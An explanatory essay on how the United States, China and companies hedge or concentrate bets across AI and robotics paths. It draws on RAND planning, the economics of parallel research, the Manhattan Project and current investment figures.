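# Hedging in the rivalry between great powers over AI and robotics

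## What does it mean to hedge in a contest over technology?

The United States and China are competing for the lead in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics, and nobody knows which technical path will add most to a country's power. The most important may be ever larger language models (the systems behind products such as ChatGPT), robots that learn by acting in the physical world, or the wide use of existing AI in factories, offices and armies. Governments and companies have to commit money years before they learn the answer. Some put most of it on one path, while others hedge by spreading money and effort over several, so that a wrong forecast does less damage.

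Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, dislikes calling this contest a "race." He points out in *The Bitter Lessons* (2025) that the space race had an agreed destination, the Moon, whereas no company or government can say where AI is heading. Colin Kahl's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) adds that the United States and China compete in many domains at once and are not converging on the same path to leadership.

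Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman break this uncertainty into three questions in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Will progress accelerate towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far outpaces people and can improve itself, or level off for a long period? Will rivals find breakthroughs easy to copy? Is China racing for the frontier (the most capable AI systems at a given time), or putting its resources elsewhere and planning to imitate? Two answers to each question make eight possible worlds, and a sensible policy in one can be a waste in another. If progress continues to superintelligence, even a narrow lead could be decisive, and enormous spending on the frontier makes sense. If it levels off, more of the money should go to adoption. If copying is easy, fast following (letting a rival make the breakthrough, then copying it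 quickly and cheaply) becomes attractive. Sullivan and Feldman complain that confident advice on AI usually assumes one of these worlds.

### Hedges, bets and options

A hedge is a second commitment that someone makes to reduce the harm if the first turns out to be wrong. A company that stakes its future on language models hedges when it also pays a team to work on robots that learn by touch.

Planners at RAND, an American policy institute, defined hedging more strictly in work for the US Army. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) define a hedging action as one that prepares an organisation for the failure of one of its important assumptions. Insurance is the classic example. The planner picks an assumption that the plan depends on and that events could plausibly overturn, imagines a world in which it has failed, and works out what to do now to keep good choices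 open in that world. Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), distinguishes hedging from a "shaping action", which tries to keep the assumption true. For someone with an unreliable car and a dinner date, taking the car to the garage is shaping, while arranging to borrow a neighbour's car if their own breaks down is hedging.

Shaping and hedging are easy to confuse in AI. American export controls on advanced chips are a shaping action, since they are meant to make it harder for rivals to catch up. They would do little to help the United States if it had backed the wrong technical path, whereas funding a different path would hedge against that mistake. The RAND method also calls for signposts, which are events or thresholds that show an assumption is weakening. For a bet on language models, one signpost might be a series of much larger models that perform hardly better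 than their predecessors.

Hedging here is meant in the investor's sense, and the choice is between technologies and suppliers, not allies. Diplomats use the word differently. Kuik (2021), in *Getting hedging right*, applies it to smaller states that avoid taking sides between rival powers to keep a fallback, and Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, describes South Korea, Singapore and India doing so over AI.

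The opposite of a hedge is a concentrated bet, which puts most resources into one technical path in the hope of a larger win. An AI company makes one when it gives nearly all its chips to training a single, larger language model. Ariel Levite and Athanasios Platias, in an essay for CFIR, the Council for International Relations–Greece, compare the choice to investing. A single asset can bring extraordinary returns if its central assumption proves correct, while a spread of assets gives up some of that gain for resilience. They concede that countries are not investment funds, but they understate how much this difference favours concentration. Buying shares in a second company does not weaken the first, whereas a country that divides its engineers and chips among three paths may leave all three short. If a narrow lead is decisive, second place on each path could be worth less than first place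 on one.

A portfolio is all the technical paths that a state or company funds at one time. A government that pays for language models, drones and brain research has a portfolio even if language models get nine-tenths of the money, so a long list of projects is weak evidence of hedging. Parallel paths are several approaches to the same goal, such as three rival designs for a robot hand, that a funder backs at once until one proves best. The right number of paths to back is partly a mathematical question.

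A second path works as a hedge only if its correlation with the first is low, meaning the two don't tend to succeed or fail together. Backing language models from two rival laboratories is a poor hedge if both need the same imported chips, because one embargo could stop both.

An option is a small investment that keeps open the right to expand later, once the investor knows more. *Strategy Under Uncertainty* (Courtney, Kirkland and Viguerie, 1997) gives the example of a chemical company that is unsure of a new process. The company buys the right to license the process within a set period, or converts only a few of its old plants, then scales up or stops depending on the results. A carmaker that tries ten humanoid robots in one factory before ordering thousands holds the same kind of option.

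Courtney and colleagues distinguish options from "no-regrets moves", which are worthwhile whatever happens. Sullivan and Feldman expect most versions of the future to need computing power, energy, skilled people, basic research and manufacturing capacity, so investing in these comes close to a no-regrets move in AI. But if nearly every path needs computing power, a shortage would hurt nearly all of them at once, and a portfolio that looks varied would be highly correlated.

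### The technical paths

A large language model is an AI system that learns from vast amounts of text, and often images, to predict what comes next. Google engineers proposed the transformer, the design behind today's models, in 2017. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* that during training the model picks up statistical regularities in how words and parts of words occur together, and later uses them to answer a user.

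Scaling means improving AI by using more computing power, data and money. It relies on "scaling laws", which Segal (2026), in *The AI Balance of Power*, summarises as the idea that performance rises at predictable rates as models, data sets and computing power grow. This predictability attracts investors because a company can estimate the gain from a larger model before committing capital spending on lasting assets such as data centres, chips and factories. Many leaders of frontier laboratories expect the laws to keep holding, but other researchers are more sceptical. They disagree largely about whether scaling alone will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most or all mental tasks, though definitions vary.

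Embodied AI senses and acts in the physical world through robots, vehicles or drones. It is not another name for humanoid robots. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, noted in a 2025 paper that many humanoids can do little more than sit at a reception desk and wave, while a self-driving car qualifies as embodied AI. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the ambition with a car plant. Today's factory robot typically repeats one task in one place. Embodied robots would move along the line, build a sports car and then a light truck, adapt when something changed, and share what they learned.

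Some researchers see embodied AI as a rival route to AGI because a robot can learn directly from physical events, such as dropping a glass, while a language model learns from descriptions that people have already selected and simplified. In 2025 they also pointed to language models' poor reasoning and mathematics, a criticism that has not held up well. Their claim that general intelligence needs contact with the physical world does not depend on that criticism, but it is still a hypothesis.

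World models are AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, including in response to their own actions. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes a compact internal representation of the environment that makes such predictions possible. A robot with a good world model can estimate, before it pushes a cup, whether the cup will slide or tip over. According to *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), researchers now use these models to generate synthetic experience for robots to practise on, to compare possible actions and to stand in for a simulator. The survey also warns that impressive AI video is not necessarily progress in robotics, because a plausible scene may be useless to a robot if what happens in it does not follow from the robot's movements.

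Brain-inspired AI copies the brain's structure or learning rules more closely than ordinary neural networks do. Ordinary networks were also first inspired by biology, but engineers enlarge them by adding neurons, layers and connections, whereas a brain has many types of neuron, selective wiring and specialised regions. One line of work uses "spiking" networks, in which the timing of signals matters. Its supporters hope, among other things, to replace the compute-intensive procedure that trains today's models. If they succeeded, brain-inspired AI would be the path least correlated with scaling, because it would depend less on the same training method and the same number of chips.

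Researchers on all these paths compete for the same money, computing power and talent. Hannas and colleagues quote the AI researcher François Chollet, who said that language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room", and they call reliance on one research approach a "monoculture".

Yet the paths also support one another. Engineers typically build embodied systems by adding modules for vision and movement to a language model that does the reasoning. One reason for this design, according to *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026), is that language models can learn from extremely large data sets. *Embodied AI* (2025) describes systems in which the language model breaks an instruction into steps and a world model keeps the resulting actions consistent with physics.

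An investment can protect against one wrong assumption and leave its owner fully exposed to another. For example, a robotics programme built on a language model is a poor hedge against language models stalling, because the robots' reasoning would stall too. It is a much better hedge against the possibility that language models keep improving but the economic and military gains go to whoever can put them into machines.

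### Four levels of spreading

States and companies can spread their bets at four levels, and a spread at one says little about the others.

A state can hedge across technologies by funding AI alongside others such as batteries, biotechnology and shipbuilding. The returns are fairly weakly correlated, since a battery industry still has customers if AI disappoints. Levite and Platias see a second benefit in the links between fields. AI may help chemists find a better battery, and a country that already has the mines, refineries and factories to produce it can use the discovery sooner.

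**Across routes to advanced AI.** Hedging here means funding more than one of the technical paths above. Hannas and colleagues worry about how long it takes to change course. A developer that has funded only language models may struggle to switch quickly if they fall short of AGI.

**Between the frontier and diffusion.** Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy or an army. In CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, Richard Gray and Michael Gary present the choice between the frontier and diffusion as a choice between two theories of where AI's value comes from. Those who fund the frontier expect the most capable models to transform productivity, while those who fund diffusion expect models fitted to particular commercial needs to bring solid gains sooner. Either approach can go wrong. Ball points out that engineers may spend years adapting current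 models to factory work, only for the next generation to do the job without those adaptations. A country that funds only the frontier risks having the best model but few firms able to use it.

A buyer can hedge by dividing its purchases of chips, models or energy among several suppliers. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) reports that when Washington relaxed its controls on the H200, one of Nvidia's advanced chips, Beijing limited imports to favour Chinese chipmakers. A domestic supplier may be worse or more expensive in ordinary times, but the buyer can still use it if foreign supply stops. Suppliers can also be foreign. Airbnb, an American company, relies on Qwen, a model from China's Alibaba, for its customer service.

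Commentators often confuse these levels. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre, objected to articles that took China's enthusiasm for diffusion as a sign that it had lost interest in AGI, when it was pursuing both diffusion and several routes to AGI. The opposite mistake is also possible. A state might divide its funding equally among AI, batteries and biotechnology but spend all its AI money on language models that run on one company's chips. It would then be hedged across technologies but not across routes to AI or suppliers.

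A spread can come from a government that deliberately tries several things, as when Beijing encourages local governments to experiment with different approaches to embodied AI. One instrument for this is the guidance fund, an investment fund that China's central or local governments set up to buy stakes in companies in favoured industries. A spread can also arise without a plan, because thousands of companies, universities and investors choose separately. Sullivan and Feldman note that Washington does not own the leading American laboratories or decide what they build. It influences them through export controls, tax credits, research grants and public signals about what it considers important.

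Investors who decide separately may each have good reasons to back language models, and their decisions can add up to a concentrated bet that no one intended. Ball thinks much of the American commitment to deep learning, the family of methods behind language models, came about this way. Having many competing companies can make this concentration hard to see. Sullivan and Feldman consider whether, in an all-out race to superintelligence, Washington should merge development into a single project or keep several laboratories running in parallel. Several laboratories protect the country if one of them fails, but if they all train similar models on similar chips, they offer no protection against a failure of the method.

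## When does it pay to follow several technical paths at once?

Another path is worth funding when the value of the added chance of success exceeds the path's cost. The chance of success is easy to calculate if the paths are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the others. If each path works with probability p, all n paths fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one works with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 50%, one path offers a 50% chance of success, two offer 75%, three 87.5% and four about 94%. Each added path raises the chance by less than the one before because it matters only if all the others fail.

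Correlation between paths can eliminate the gain from following more than one. If two paths each have a 50% chance of success and always succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 50%, at twice the price of a single path. If their correlation coefficient is 0.5 (0 means the paths are unrelated, and 1 means they always succeed or fail together), that chance is 62.5%.

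Two AI projects that both need imported chips share a risk, so pursuing both helps less than if they were independent. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the chips keep arriving. If they do, each project has a 62.5% chance of working, and if they don't, neither works. Each project then has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is about 69%, compared with 75% for two independent projects. Adding more projects that need the chips would bring that chance closer to 80%, but only a project that doesn't need them could raise it above 80%.

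Success on different paths can also be negatively correlated, which makes hedging especially effective. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) point out in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* that in basic research there is sometimes only one right way to solve a problem, and nobody knows which it is. If exactly one of two theories must be correct, backing both makes success certain.

The number of paths worth funding depends on the prize, the cost of each path and its odds of success. If each path independently succeeds with probability p, the nth path adds p(1 − p)^(n − 1) to the chance that at least one succeeds. It is worth funding if the prize multiplied by this figure exceeds its cost. Suppose success is worth $100 billion and each path costs $5 billion. With 50% odds per path, four paths are best, because a fifth would add only about $3 billion in expected value. With 20% odds the best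 number rises to seven, and doubling the prize raises it to ten. Scherer (2011) reaches the same rule with more general models in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, finding that larger benefits and lower odds both justify more paths. But lower odds justify more paths only up to a point. At 4% odds and a $100 billion prize, even the first path has an expected return of only $4 billion, less than its $5 billion cost, so no path is worth funding.

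The reasoning so far assumes that one success is enough, which may not be true of AI, where better language models and better robots would each be worth having. Scherer compares such cases to throwing darts at random at a board with 100 hidden prizes, most of them small and a few enormous. Profits from real innovations are similarly uneven, with the most profitable tenth earning between 48% and 93% of the total. When throws cost little, the most profitable number is 100 or more, even though about 36 of every 100 land on a prize already won. When the average throw barely breaks even, the best number is between 15 and 40. An organisation that favours one broad approach keeps hitting the same part of the board, so its extra throws are worth less.

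### Nelson's fighter aircraft

Richard Nelson, an economist at RAND, studied parallel development for the US Air Force between 1959 and 1961. In his best-known example, which Scherer sets out in detail, the Air Force wants a new fighter but does not know which design will turn out well. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Each prototype has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. A poor design will also fly eventually, but needs another $100 million and 50 months. If several designs prove good, the Air Force picks one at random. If none does, it finishes a poor one.

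With one prototype, the expected cost is $10 million for the prototype, plus 40% of $50 million and 60% of $100 million, or $90 million. The expected time, weighted the same way, is 58 months. A second prototype cuts the chance of having only poor designs from 60% to 36%. The Air Force then spends $20 million on prototypes, but the expected cost of finishing the aircraft falls from $80 million to $68 million. This lowers the total expected cost to $88 million and the expected time to 50.8 months.

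A third prototype costs another $10 million and cuts the cost of finishing development by only $7.2 million. It also saves about 4.3 months, so whether it is worth building depends on the cost of delay. Nelson assumed each month of delay costs $1 million, which makes three prototypes the best choice. A fourth would be worth building only if a month of delay cost more than about $2.2 million.

| Plan | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost plus $1 million per month |
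|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Up to three, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

The last row comes from Scherer's reply. Nelson compared building several prototypes at once with building only one, and overlooked trying designs in turn. The Air Force could build one prototype, finish it if the tests go well, and otherwise drop it and build another, accepting the third however it turns out. On average it would build fewer than two. This plan costs $80.4 million, less than any of the parallel plans, but takes 65.7 months. It beats building three at once only if each month of delay costs less than about $540,000.

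Scherer also objected to treating delay as a fixed monthly charge. A late project loses the benefits it would have brought in the meantime, so delay does more harm when those benefits are large. A government that thinks a short lead in AI could be decisive should therefore fund several paths at once, while one that expects to copy a rival cheaply can try paths in turn or wait.

Combining parallel and sequential trials often works better than either alone. In one of Scherer's simulations, each trial costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and a success brings in $25,000 a year. If all the trials must happen in one round, the best plan is to run 108, which gives a 66% chance of success. With two rounds, the best plan allows up to 174 trials, because a success in the first round makes the second unnecessary, and the chance of success rises to 83%. Profits are substantially higher even though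 the expected wait grows from 1 year to 1.42 years. A third or fourth round adds little.

If researchers learn from failures what to try next, it is better to follow the paths one at a time. There is more reason to follow several at once if teams help one another as they go.

Nelson's case for parallel paths depends on the prototype being cheap and informative. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommends them when the technical advance is large, nobody can tell which design is best, and a prototype costs little compared with the whole system. His RAND colleague Burton Klein explained in *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (1962) that in some projects a developer has to spend the full $100 million before the estimates improve, and so may as well commit to the option that looks best. If $15 million or $20 million would settle much of the uncertainty, it makes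 more sense to start several projects and drop the weaker ones.

Klein thought most military projects were of this more forgiving kind. A test of a preliminary jet engine might cost $5 million to $15 million, and it predicted final performance much better than a design study did. By the time a developer had spent a third to half of the budget, it was usually fairly clear which engines would be good.

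In a comment printed with Klein's paper, Scherer agreed that doubts about technical feasibility fade early, but found that doubts about reliability, running costs and military usefulness last until late in a project. Robots seem likely to follow the same pattern. A laboratory can show fairly cheaply that a robot hand can fold a shirt, but it takes much longer to learn whether the hand can do so all day, for years, at a price a factory would pay. Early demonstrations are therefore a better guide to which robot designs are possible than to which will prove useful.

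### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, is the most famous case of following parallel paths. A bomb needed either uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, or plutonium, which had to be made in a nuclear reactor. In 1942, Scherer notes, the authorities were supporting five ways to produce these materials and expected each to cost about $100 million.

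Three of the routes separated uranium isotopes. Gaseous diffusion pushed uranium gas through a porous barrier that lighter molecules cross more easily. The centrifuge spun the gas so that the heavier molecules collected at the outside. Electromagnetic separation used a magnet to bend a stream of charged particles, which deflected the lighter ones more. The remaining routes were reactors that made plutonium. Gosling's official history counts the reactors as one route, for a total of four.

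The favoured method for separating uranium-235 kept changing. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project 2010* (2010), many scientists at first thought the centrifuge the best hope, while a single electromagnetic machine of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram. In July 1941 a British committee dismissed every method except gaseous diffusion, but that November an American committee judged the centrifuge further advanced. By March 1942 Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley had made such progress with the electromagnetic method that Vannevar Bush, the head of wartime research, told President Roosevelt it might lead to a short cut. Gaseous diffusion, meanwhile, was ranked lower because engineers were struggling to make the barrier it needed.

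In May 1942 James Conant, one of the programme's leaders, wrote to Bush that the five methods looked equally promising but might differ by six months or a year in reaching production. Dropping two or three of them could mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes this letter as the reasoning behind the whole programme. Later that month the committee in charge, which could not identify a front-runner either, recommended pushing all the methods as fast as possible. By the autumn the electromagnetic method was ahead, and the committee considered relying on it alone until Conant talked its members out of it, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

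On 12 November 1942 the Manhattan Project's leaders cancelled plans for a centrifuge plant to enrich uranium, although the centrifuge had once looked like the best method. The Department of Energy's *Centrifuges* reports that experimental machines were separating only 60% as much as theory predicted, so a plant producing 100 grams a day might need 25,000 of them instead of 6,000. The machines also vibrated badly at high speeds, and their motors, shafts and bearings kept failing. The leaders sent the other methods straight to full scale, skipping the pilot plants, while a small centrifuge research effort continued until January 1944.

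By then pilot centrifuges had come close to the enrichment that theory predicted, as Reed found from army documents in *Centrifugation and the Manhattan Project*. The centrifuge later became the preferred method of poorer countries seeking enriched uranium. Neither fact makes the cancellation a mistake, because the leaders needed a bomb before the war ended and a method that matured afterwards could not help them.

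The Manhattan Project's remaining parallel paths proved useful in 1944. By that spring, none of the separation methods was enriching uranium enough. The simplest bomb design, a gun that fired one piece of nuclear material into another, also turned out not to work with plutonium. Lenfle describes how the project recovered by using its backups. A small group at the Los Alamos laboratory had been studying implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a plutonium core from all sides. In two weeks, the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, moved most of its effort to this design.

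Oppenheimer suggested reviving thermal diffusion to enrich uranium, a method in which the lighter uranium gathers near a hot wall. Government advisers had rejected it in 1940 as not worth pursuing. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant. Thermal diffusion then supplied slightly enriched uranium to gaseous diffusion, which supplied the electromagnetic plant, so methods that had competed for two years became stages of a single process.

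The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n leaves out this kind of gain because it treats paths as substitutes. A similar gain could arise in robotics if language models and world models turn out to depend on each other. A country that had dropped either one would then be missing one of the two parts it needs.

Still, the Manhattan Project makes following several paths look better than it usually is, because people study the project for its success. Governments also rarely have such a clear goal, so much money and so little time, except in emergencies such as the pandemic that led to Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme. Lenfle also reports that RAND's early research found that the benefit of extra paths fell quickly after three or four.

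### The case for concentrating

Unlike AI paths that have to share engineers and chips, the second prototype in Nelson's example does not hold back the first. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that society generally gains from running several projects on the same problem, but they allow an exception for increasing returns to scale, where doubling the effort on a project more than doubles what it yields. If this effect outweighs the benefit of diversification, pursuing only one project is best.

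Suppose a country's whole budget would give one path a 60% chance of success. Splitting the budget equally between two independent paths is better only if each half-funded path has more than about a 37% chance. If each has a 45% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. If each has a 30% chance, it is 51%, so funding one path is better. In that case half the money gives half the chance, so concentrating can be better even when returns are constant. Splitting is better only when additional money on a path raises its chance of success by clearly less than earlier money did.

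Following several technical paths at once makes more sense when the approach itself may be wrong, because no amount of money makes a wrong approach work, so returns on any one path diminish quickly. The case for concentrating on one path is stronger when the approach is sound but the project may be too small, since more money then raises the chance of success more directly.

Scherer's comment on Klein's paper adds two drawbacks of parallel projects that don't appear in a budget. They spread the few outstanding engineers thinly, and they can give managers more alternatives than they have time to judge, a problem Scherer had seen stall programmes. He also guessed that less than 30% of the deviations from planned time and cost in military projects came from technical difficulties that nobody could have foreseen or avoided, which would make hedging less valuable. Klein replied that the right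 decision usually looks obvious in retrospect, and that expert reviews he had read left the important questions open until development was well advanced. Klein's argument is stronger here, because a planner has to choose without hindsight. But it doesn't resolve Scherer's worry about scarce talent, which applies directly to AI.

The scaling of language models only partly fits the case for concentration, because scaling laws make returns predictable but not necessarily increasing. In their usual form, a model's prediction error falls by the same proportion each time its developers multiply the computing power by the same factor. Going from ten units to a hundred therefore brings the same proportional improvement as going from one to ten but takes ten times as much additional computing power, so returns diminish by this measure.

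A lower prediction error is valuable only for what it lets a model do. A model's value could jump when it becomes reliable enough to work unattended or good enough to speed up AI research. In that case, a laboratory that could afford only half the necessary training run would get much less than half the benefit. A trained model can also serve any number of users without wearing out, although each use takes some computing power. These are good reasons to put most of the money for large training runs into the approach that currently works best.

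They are much weaker reasons to stop exploring. Testing a new method on a small model costs little compared with training a frontier system, so Nelson's condition of a cheap prototype seems to hold. But some methods may perform impressively only at large scale. A small test would then wrongly reject them, and the developer would face Klein's harder case, in which only the full investment settles the question. A developer might therefore sensibly put most of its computing power into scaling and still pay for a few medium-sized trials of other methods, large enough to show whether they improve with size.

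### When a rival is choosing too

Competition gives rivals a reason to look for something different, but Dasgupta and Maskin found that they don't differ enough. In their model, two firms each choose a research project. The more similar the projects are, the more likely they are to succeed or fail together, and unusual projects cost more. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, since making the same discovery twice adds nothing. The firm with the better result takes the whole reward.

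The two firms choose projects that are more alike than would be best for society. When one firm moves to a more unusual project, its rival becomes more likely to succeed if that firm fails. Society benefits, but the firm earns nothing from this, so it has too little reason to choose a different project. Dasgupta and Maskin tentatively reached the same conclusion for projects that either succeed or fail, and in their version the winner need not collect the full benefit. Their finding compares competing firms with an ideal planner who has the same number of research teams.

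Rivals also spend too much and, in many cases, take too much risk. Suppose a competitor's result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5. A firm can choose a project with the same range, or one with the same average whose result could fall anywhere between 3 and 6. The wider range raises the firm's expected reward from 2.33 to 2.61. Most of that increase comes from better discoveries, but some comes at the expense of the competitor, whose expected reward falls by about 0.06. Because the firm ignores that loss, it will pay too much for the riskier project. Together, the results suggest that a race can lead firms to take large risks on rather similar methods.

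Rivalry between states can strengthen the tendency to choose the same technical path, because a state may fear falling behind more than it values the discovery. Suppose path A has a 60% chance of working and path B has an independent 40% chance. The leading state takes A. Its equally capable rival can either copy A, in which case both succeed or both fail, or take B.

| The rival's position and choice | Rival wins alone | Tie | Rival loses | At least one state succeeds |
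|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, copies A | 0% | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Equal, takes B | 16% | 48% | 36% | 76% |
| Far behind on A, copies A | 0% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Far behind on A, takes B | 16% | 48% | 36% | 76% |

Suppose one state takes path A, which has a 60% chance of working, and an equal rival can either copy it or take path B, which has an independent 40% chance. A rival that copies A always ties. A rival that takes B wins alone 16% of the time, when B works and A fails, and loses 36% of the time, when A works and B fails. Copying is the better choice unless the rival values winning alone more than 2.25 times as much as avoiding a loss. Copying protects each state against losing to the other, but it lowers the chance that at least one succeeds from 76% to 60%, because neither has an alternative if A fails.

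The choice changes for a rival that is too far behind on A to catch up. If it also pursues A, it loses whenever A works, which is 60% of the time, and it never wins. If it pursues B instead, its chance of losing falls to 36% and it has a 16% chance of winning alone. A trailing state, which is how many Americans see China in frontier AI, can therefore have a selfish reason to add variety by choosing a different path, while an equal competitor does not.

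Real rivals can also split their effort or copy later. The leader could keep a small team on B, which would reduce the trailing state's chance of winning alone. If the trailing state chose B but managed to copy A in five of every nine cases where only A worked, its chance of losing would fall from 36% to 16%, and choosing B would be as good as copying A from the start. The leader might copy B as well, which would take away some of the trailing state's wins. Knowledge can also spill over between paths. Better chips developed for A might raise B's chance of success, while a shared weakness in those chips would make the two paths more likely to succeed or fail together.

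More recent models let firms choose a set of projects. *Research Joint Ventures* (Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler, 2024) models two firms seeking the same innovation. Only one of many possible projects leads to it, and nobody knows which. The firms have limited budgets and have to borrow at interest to try more projects. Working separately, they duplicate some of each other's projects. A joint venture can drop the duplicates and spend the savings on projects that neither firm would have tried.

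A joint venture between two firms makes success more likely unless the firms compete fiercely in selling their products and borrowing is cheap. In that case it makes success less likely, because neither firm can get ahead alone and both may prefer to keep the savings. Brunner and colleagues also show that the chance of innovation can rise while total research spending falls. Two countries with equal budgets may therefore have quite different chances of finding the right path.

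Merging laboratories does not guarantee a variety of technical approaches. Brunner and colleagues report that mergers make research less diverse in two earlier models of project choice, by Letina (2016) and Gilbert (2019), while in their own model mergers can either increase or reduce innovation. The single American project that Sullivan and Feldman consider would remove some duplication, but it would widen the search only if its managers spent the savings on different methods.

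*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) models a race along a single path. Each of two firms advances a technology until it decides to stop. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's, and each advance at the frontier increases the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the model may also apply to the United States and China.

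When the firms can see each other's decisions immediately, they stop at or before a definite point, though competition can carry them further than a monopolist would go. Both may race until disaster strikes if news of a rival's decision arrives too slowly, or if each firm strongly suspects that the other will never stop. The model has only one path, so the firms choose only how far to go. A safer second path might give a worried firm another way to compete, but hedging with an equally dangerous path would bring its own risk of disaster.

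## How much do states and companies spend on AI and on robots?

American companies and investors spend far more on AI than Chinese ones do, but the size of the gap depends on the measure. In 2025 investors put 23 times as much into American AI companies as into Chinese ones, while the largest American technology companies spend only five or six times as much as their Chinese rivals on data centres and chips. China may be ahead in robotics, since its embodied AI companies raised about $13 billion in the first half of 2026.

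### The newest figures

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) counts private investment in AI each year, covering venture capital, private equity and similar deals for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. According to its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, $12.4 billion into Chinese ones and $20.9 billion into European ones. The European figure includes $5.9 billion for the United Kingdom, so companies in the European Union received at most about $15 billion.

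A 2025 CNBC comparison based on PitchBook's deal database put American AI and robotics deals at over $160 billion and Chinese ones at just over $10 billion, a ratio of about 16 to one. The two databases define AI differently, so the rise in the ratio from 16 to 23 is weak evidence that the gap is widening. Stanford HAI's own series is better evidence, with American investment growing by 160% in 2025 and Chinese investment by 32%. A few huge deals account for much of the American lead. OpenAI alone raised $40 billion in one round, more than three times what all Chinese AI companies raised that year.

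Figures for private investment leave out the biggest spenders. Companies such as Amazon and Microsoft build data centres with their own profits and borrowed money, and record this as capital spending. For 2026 Amazon plans $220 billion, Alphabet (Google's parent company) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX, which includes the AI company xAI, up to $88 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the total of these figures at $828 billion, more than the market value of ExxonMobil.

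The credit-rating agency Moody's expects the six largest American cloud companies to spend over $785 billion in 2026, and China's leading technology companies to spend between $140 billion and $165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027 (Caixin Global, 2026). The Chinese companies spent about $65 billion in 2025. Europe has no companies on this scale. Evertiq's *AI boom pushes hyperscaler CapEx towards USD 830 billion in 2026* (2026) lists the nine biggest cloud companies that the research firm TrendForce tracks, and all of them are American or Chinese.

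These forecasts can be checked against company accounts. Between July and September 2026, Amazon spent $77.3 billion, Alphabet $51.4 billion and Microsoft $45.2 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard*. In the same months Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan and Tencent 81.4 billion yuan, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars, Anxieties about Profit Payback*. Together the two Chinese companies spent about $20 billion, a rate of $79 billion a year. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is considering spending up to $70 billion in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *ByteDance gets $37.6b loan, Asia’s second-largest in 2026*. If it spent the full amount, the three companies' total would be roughly $149 billion, within the range Moody's expects for the whole group. That total is probably a little high for the three, because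 Tencent spent more in that quarter than in all of 2025, but it excludes Baidu and other companies.

Governments spend much less than companies. Stanford HAI counts $20.4 billion in American public contracts and grants for AI between 2013 and 2024, and $3.7 billion in European public contracts, including $1.6 billion in the United Kingdom. In China, much of the state's money goes through guidance funds, which researchers estimate invested $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion in AI companies. Beijing also announced a national AI fund of $8.4 billion in January 2025. Local governments and state banks followed with their own programmes, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times reprinted as *China Has a Different Vision for AI. It Might Be Smarter*.

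In robotics, Chinese embodied AI companies raised 93.5 billion yuan (about $13 billion) in 322 deals in the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier. Reuters took the figure from the data firm ITjuzi, in a story that Arab News carried. The closest figure that includes American companies is Stanford HAI's worldwide total of $7.8 billion for robotics companies in 2025, which it does not divide by country.

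The American military plans the largest increase. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and "contested logistics" (supplying forces under attack) in fiscal year 2027 (DefenseScoop, 2026). With defences against enemy drones, the request comes to about $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Most of it would go to one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had $225.9 million the year before. China's published defence budget has no separate line for AI or autonomous weapons.

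| What the figure counts | Period | United States | China | Europe | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI companies | 2025 | $285.9bn | $12.4bn | $20.9bn | Stanford HAI |
| Capital spending by the largest technology companies, Moody's forecast | 2026 | over $785bn (six companies) | $140–165bn | – | Caixin Global |
| Capital spending, companies' own plans | 2026 | up to $828bn (five companies) | – | – | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
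| Capital spending already made | July–September 2026 | $173.9bn (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft) | about $20bn (Alibaba, Tencent) | – | Asianet Newsable; City News Service |
| Public contracts and grants for AI (Europe: contracts only) | 2013–2024 | $20.4bn | – | $3.7bn | Stanford HAI |
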